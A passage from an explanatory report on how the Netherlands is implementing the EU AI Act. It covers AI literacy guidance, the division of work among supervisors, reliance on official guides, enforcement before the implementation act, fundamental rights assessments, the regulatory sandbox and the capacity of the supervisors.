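A survey commissioned by the IT company Uniserver suggests that municipalities had reason for that fear. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reports that 55% of municipal employees used AI tools without formal guidelines or support. But the researchers asked IT decision-makers, who may not know what their colleagues do, and Uniserver sells digital infrastructure. Organisations also wanted help. The consultancy PBLQ (2025) spoke to nine of them for a white paper on AI literacy in the public sector, and called on policymakers at the end of the paper to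 tackle the difficulties.

The AP promised a targeted survey of Dutch organisations and a second seminar for 2026. It is unclear whether either took place, and no results appear to have come out by early December. The AP also doesn't appear to have revised its guides after the omnibus. Its public advice that summer was about other subjects. Monterie reported the AP's call to prepare for the fundamental rights assessment, and Digital Government's *Working with generative AI* (2026) announced a checklist and a guide on generative AI and the GDPR.

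The older literacy guides remain usable. All four steps support the development of literacy, so an organisation that follows them should have little trouble showing that it meets the new Article 4. The law no longer requires each role to reach an "adequate" level, though that is still a reasonable goal.

### The central government's blueprint

Public bodies can also use a more detailed plan by the team behind the central government's inventory guide. *Blauwdruk AI-geletterdheidsprogramma* (Van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025) divides a literacy programme into seven phases. An organisation completes preparation, analysis, design and launch once, then keeps repeating execution, evaluation and redesign.

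The blueprint's content is close to that of the AP's guidance, with an inventory, a baseline and goals for each group, but it is more practical because it lists actions, tools and results for every phase. During the analysis, for example, the organisation uses the decision aid to help map its systems and a self-assessment to measure literacy. In the design phase it chooses performance indicators, decides how often to report on them and names an owner. At the launch it trains "AI champions" in its teams, who later help to evaluate the programme. The table of contents may confuse readers, because it lists chapters on classifying AI systems and doesn't match the text.

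Van Ham and colleagues write that one-off training on the opportunities and risks of AI, or a course on writing prompts, isn't enough. This applies to the two free e-learning courses that Digital Government announced for civil servants in August 2026, one on prompting and one on responsible use and the relevant laws. They are a convenient start, but a general course can't teach caseworkers what tends to go wrong in the particular software they use.

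The blueprint also aims for an adequate level of AI literacy among everyone involved, which was the old standard, and it has organisations track learning results more closely than the AP considers necessary. Van Ham and colleagues couldn't estimate the cost because public bodies differ so much. The effort is probably worthwhile for a ministry with dozens of systems, but a small municipality with one chatbot would do better to start with the AP's four steps.

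### Who would supervise Article 4

The cabinet's letter of April 2026 divides the bans, the high-risk uses and the transparency duties among the planned supervisors, but doesn't assign Article 4, on AI literacy, to any of them. The AP is the obvious candidate, since it wrote the guides, calls literacy a focus area and is to supervise most of Annex III. But literacy isn't tied to one type of system, so the legislature could instead let each authority check it in its own field. DNB, for example, might then ask a bank how it trains its staff. Other member states may face the same question, since Interface wants European and national authorities to agree on which national body is responsible for AI literacy.

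The implementation act could settle this. The ministry published its draft for consultation before the EU legislators agreed on the new Article 4, so the draft could not reflect the final wording. Van Weel expected the omnibus to require only limited changes to the bill. Organisations can check the version that goes to the House of Representatives for Article 4.

Some commentators, including the blogger Tarry Singh (2026), wrote that national authorities would get the power to enforce Article 4 on 2 August 2026. Enforcement did not begin in the Netherlands that day because the authorities still lacked their powers under the Act.

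It is also uncertain whether breaching Article 4 could lead to a fine. Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines for breaches of the bans and certain other articles, and MuchSkills points out that Article 4 isn't among them. However, Article 99 also requires member states to set penalties for infringements of the Act more generally, so Dutch law could penalise breaches of Article 4. A heavy penalty seems unlikely, given that the cabinet aims to keep the burden of implementation low.

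Poor AI literacy is more likely to cost an organisation money indirectly. According to the AP, a supervisor assessing an incident may count a demonstrable lack of literacy against the organisation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) warns of legal liability, and of an indirect fine if misleading information spreads. The risk increases for deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III on 2 December 2027, when Article 26 starts requiring them to have competent, trained people oversee those systems. Article 99 does set a fine for breaching Article 26, of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. An employer that has untrained recruiters oversee software that ranks applicants could then be fined for breaching Article 26, even if nobody enforces Article 4.

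## What the guidance is worth when a supervisor asks questions

An organisation that has followed the government's guidance may still have to defend its conclusions. If a company used the AI Act Guide to decide that its system was not high-risk, and a supervisor disagreed in 2028, the company would have to base its defence on the Act. The economics ministry states in the Guide that nobody can derive rights from it and that the text of the Act takes precedence. Good-faith reliance on the Guide could still help the company, though probably more to avoid or reduce a fine than to escape the duties for high-risk systems.

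### Relying on guidance in good faith

Dutch administrative law protects legitimate expectations. In a 2019 ruling about a roof terrace in Amsterdam, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State set out a three-step test. Someone relying on an expectation must first show that officials appeared to take a deliberate position on how the authority would use its powers in that person's case. The court then considers whether this counts as the position of the authority that holds the power. If it does, the court weighs the expectation against other interests, such as those of the neighbours.

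The Guide and the decision aid probably fail the first step, because they give general information and don't address a particular case. They may also fail the second, because the economics and interior ministries wrote them and neither ministry is to enforce the Act against companies. An independent authority such as the AP can read the Act differently. The RDI is a less clear case because it belongs to the ministry that wrote the Guide, but that still doesn't make a general text a commitment to one company.

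The AP's literacy guides are stronger on the second step, because the AP is likely to enforce much of the Act itself. If it later criticised an employer for not testing every employee, the employer could point out that the AP had told organisations they didn't have to. The AP would then have to explain why it had changed its position. But these guides are general too, and they don't appear to be formal policy rules. Policy rules would give more certainty, because the Dutch General Administrative Law Act normally requires an authority to follow its own.

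EU law also limits how far a company can rely on the guidance. In *Krücken* (1988), the EU Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on legitimate expectations against an unambiguous provision of EU law, even when a national authority has misapplied it. A mistake in a guide therefore can't release a company from a clear duty. Guidance from a supervisor matters most where the Act is vague, such as on how much support for AI literacy is enough.

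Good faith matters more when an authority considers a fine. Article 99 of the Act requires the authority to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, and Dutch law rules out a fine if the offender wasn't to blame. If the company that ranks job applicants had relied on version 1.0 of the Guide, which omits the rule on profiling, it could argue that an official text had misled it. The supervisor might reply that a careful company would have checked the Act, and could still order it to comply, since the rule is in Article 6. A dated PDF from the decision aid, with the reasons for each answer, would at least show that the company had tried to comply.

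### From a result to a supervisor

The result of the decision aid or the Guide also helps a user work out which supervisor to expect, but the user has to combine the system's category and field with the cabinet's plan for dividing supervision. For example, software that ranks job applicants falls under employment in Annex III, so the AP would supervise it under that plan.

An AI system used as a safety component in an electricity grid falls under critical infrastructure. In its letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat assigns this field to the RDI or the transport inspectorate ILT, "depending on the domain", but doesn't specify which would supervise electricity. The RDI seems more likely, because it already monitors the digital resilience of the energy sector, according to *Verantwoord verweven?*, its plan for 2026–2030. If a grid operator also used AI to rank job applicants,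 the AP would supervise that system.

Users mostly have to work out for themselves which authority supervises them. Both known versions of the Guide are older than the April 2026 plan, so they can't reflect it. The government's descriptions of the decision aid list the risk category and the requirements as its results, but not the supervisor. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Transparency requirements when working with AI*, a page on business.gov.nl, names the AP but leaves out the planned exception for financial institutions, so an insurer with a chatbot could prepare for the wrong authority. Organisations will be able to ask the RDI once it becomes the central contact point.

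Financial firms may also have two supervisors. The AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), which assesses whether the financial markets authority can carry out its new tasks, stresses that the AFM and the central bank must agree on when the Act covers a system and when a system is high-risk. Both will supervise banks, insurers and pension funds, and they still need a cooperation agreement. A bank that classifies its credit model with the Guide can't yet know how the two supervisors will interpret the same provision. The AFM also expects to supervise AI literacy at the firms it licenses, which suggests that the draft doesn't leave Article 4 to the AP alone.

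### What the RDI has published

A grid operator has less guidance from its likely supervisor, the RDI, than an employer has from the AP. In November 2025, the RDI's *Documenten* page listed nine publications on AI, including a proposal for the regulatory sandbox, a contribution to a parliamentary debate and the RDI and AP's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), the advice behind the cabinet's plan. These three cover how supervision should work but don't explain an operator's duties. The RDI doesn't appear to have published a compliance guide comparable to the AP's literacy guides.

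This may change, because the RDI wants to be able to guide the market even before legislation is finished. So far it seems to have relied more on direct contact. According to its annual report for 2025, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning*, the supervisors held a conference that December with organisations covered by the Act. They presented the results of a project by the RDI, the European Commission and UNESCO, in which UNESCO trained about 700 supervisors from more than 15 member states. The training covers the AI system, the context in which people use it and the other laws that apply.

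The RDI also has an AI lab that helps inspectors collect legally sound evidence, so an operator can expect technical questions about how its system works. A saved result from the decision aid won't answer them, and the operator would do better to have its test results and technical documentation ready.

### Enforcement before the implementation act

In early August 2026, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency wrote on its transparency page that the AP's algorithm department "supervises the use of AI systems in the Netherlands". That is misleading on a page about the AI Act, because the AP does not yet have its powers under the Act. The AFM writes that until it has been formally designated, it can't supervise even the rules that already apply.

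The Agency's sentence is true only in a looser sense. The AP coordinates oversight of algorithms and enforces the GDPR, which covers many AI systems. The RDI says it has supervised the use of AI since 2021, but links this to its existing work on digital infrastructure, products and services.

Organisations must comply in the meantime, and their duties are still growing. Since 2 December 2026, providers of generative AI systems that were already on the market have also had to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way. No Dutch authority can yet fine them under the Act if they don't.

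Companies would still be unwise to wait for the implementation act. Under the General Administrative Law Act, an authority can impose a penalty only if the law had defined both the offence and the penalty beforehand, so fines for earlier conduct seem unlikely. But a company whose output is still unmarked when the supervisor gets its powers will be in breach that day. People who suffer harm may also be able to sue in the civil courts even before a supervisor is appointed.

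Several authorities can already act under other laws. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, the AP can step in when an algorithm processes personal data unlawfully or when an organisation is planning such processing. The consumer and market authority ACM, which isn't among the ten planned supervisors, can act when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers. In May 2026 the AFM published recommendations on preventing discrimination, and it expects financial firms to follow them now, before its supervision of the Act begins.

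The gap is therefore smaller than it looks for the company that ranks applicants. The AP can already ask what legal basis the company has for scoring people, what it tells them and whether a recruiter really makes the decision. The AP can't ask for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, but that duty doesn't start until December 2027. For the grid operator, the GDPR is of little use if the system only processes measurements of voltage and load. The RDI would have to rely on the rules for digital infrastructure and security, which don't cover everything in the AI Act.

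Members of parliament raised this problem in questions published by the Tweede Kamer. D66 asked how the cabinet would make organisations' duties clear in the meantime, and the CDA asked how it would provide legal certainty. JA21 asked which powers supervisors could and couldn't use, and the VVD asked whether the Commission might start infringement proceedings over the delay. The government doesn't appear to have published answers by early December 2026. The cabinet's letter describes the existing powers, which partly answers JA21's question, but it doesn't explain what an organisation should do if it wants a binding view on the Act now.

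### Practising the fundamental rights assessment

In August 2026 the AP called on organisations to prepare for the fundamental rights impact assessment and offered practical help. Monterie reports that the duty to carry one out covers public bodies, companies that provide services such as public transport or health care, and organisations that use AI to assess people's financial risks. A bank that scores borrowers may therefore need an assessment even though it provides no public service.

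The organisation has to work out how the system could affect people's rights, such as equal treatment, privacy or access to housing and energy, and what it can do about those effects. It then reports to the supervisor. A municipality that assesses benefit claims with AI would report to the AP. A bank would presumably report to a financial supervisor, given the planned division of work. The grid operator wouldn't need an assessment for its safety component, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure.

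The assessment supplements the one the GDPR already requires for risky processing of personal data. An organisation that has done the GDPR assessment can reuse much of it but must also consider harm that has little to do with data protection. For example, software could handle applicants' data carefully and still reject older people more often.

The AP published an explanation and announced a pilot in which participants try out the European template for the report and get feedback from the AP on their approach. The feedback makes the pilot more useful than a general guide for an organisation with a difficult case, but feedback on an exercise isn't approval of the system. Registration closed on 21 September 2026. Organisations that missed it can still use the explanation, and they have about a year left to practise on a system they already use.

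### The regulatory sandbox

The planned sandbox would go further. Supervisors would advise providers on systems still in development, but couldn't suspend any rule. Participation is voluntary, and the sandboxes include specific measures for smaller companies and start-ups, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The RDI describes the Dutch version mainly as a conversation about rules that are still unclear, and the supervisors intend to share what they learn with others.

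The sandbox would also offer protection from fines, which none of the written guides can. Under Article 57 of the Act, authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant remains liable for any damage it causes to others. For a company with a novel system and an unclear classification, this protection from fines is much more useful than the general principle of legitimate expectations.

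The Dutch AI regulatory sandbox doesn't appear to have opened by early December 2026. The AP and the RDI led a pilot that started in 2024, and published a proposal in March 2025. In July 2025 the AP promised that the definitive version would start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*. The RDI later expected a start "in the course of 2026". In June 2026 the AFM wrote that the sandbox still had to be designed and that it couldn't estimate how many financial firms would use it.

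The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026. The VVD asked whether the cabinet would meet that date and, if not, why. The date predates the AI omnibus, so whether the Netherlands is late depends on the amended Article 57. A provider can't yet count on the sandbox for a system it wants to sell soon.

### Whether entrepreneurs know about the Act

Guidance doesn't help companies that don't know they need it. In June 2025 the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) surveyed 651 self-employed people and owners of small and medium-sized businesses. Half didn't know the AI Act, and only 7% were well informed about it. Between 2% and 3% were actively preparing for it, and more than half had no plans to prepare.

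The low share of businesses that were preparing is not very alarming, because about three in ten used applications such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and KVK notes that this kind of use usually brings only minor obligations. It is more worrying that four in ten didn't know whether the Act would affect them, even though a decision aid meant to answer that question, mainly for public bodies, had been online for five months. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 44% expected an impact, yet almost none were taking measures.

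The survey is well over a year old. It predates version 1.1 of the Guide, the AP's second literacy guide and the start of the transparency duties, so awareness has probably grown since then. There doesn't seem to be a newer survey measuring the change.

### What the supervisors can handle

The supervisors may have little time for individual questions. Only the AFM's assessment of whether the new tasks are workable, dated 11 June 2026, appears to be public so far. The AFM considers the tasks workable under certain conditions, including more staff. Its current budget framework covers four full-time posts for the Act, a number it now calls an underestimate. It licenses about 6,600 firms and would also supervise some 340 banks, insurers and pension funds under parts of the Act. That is more than 1,700 firms per post, although most are small advisers and brokers, and the AFM doesn't know how many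 use AI that the Act covers.

Besides money, the AFM needs new expertise, because it can build on little of its existing product supervision when it examines credit models. It also needs a system for reporting serious incidents and can't yet estimate the IT costs. The AFM warns that the draft act gives it no power to publish warnings or penalties. Without that power, other companies would find it harder to learn from enforcement how the AFM interprets the Act, and would rely more on general guidance.

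The AP would get far more of the work, but its budget is due to keep shrinking after the 2027 cut, to 49.4 million euros in 2030, according to Monterie. The AP says it needs 100 million. It already struggles to handle privacy complaints on time. The budget could still rise if the cabinet finds the money for the implementation act. The left-wing party PRO asked whether the AP would otherwise have to choose between its tasks, and the government doesn't appear to have published an answer to that question either.

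If the AP doesn't get the money, it will probably concentrate on serious cases and answer most questions with general guides. An employer with an ordinary recruitment tool might then go years without hearing from a supervisor, until a rejected applicant complains. By then the employer may struggle to reconstruct why it classified the tool as it did, unless it wrote down its reasons when it bought the software.
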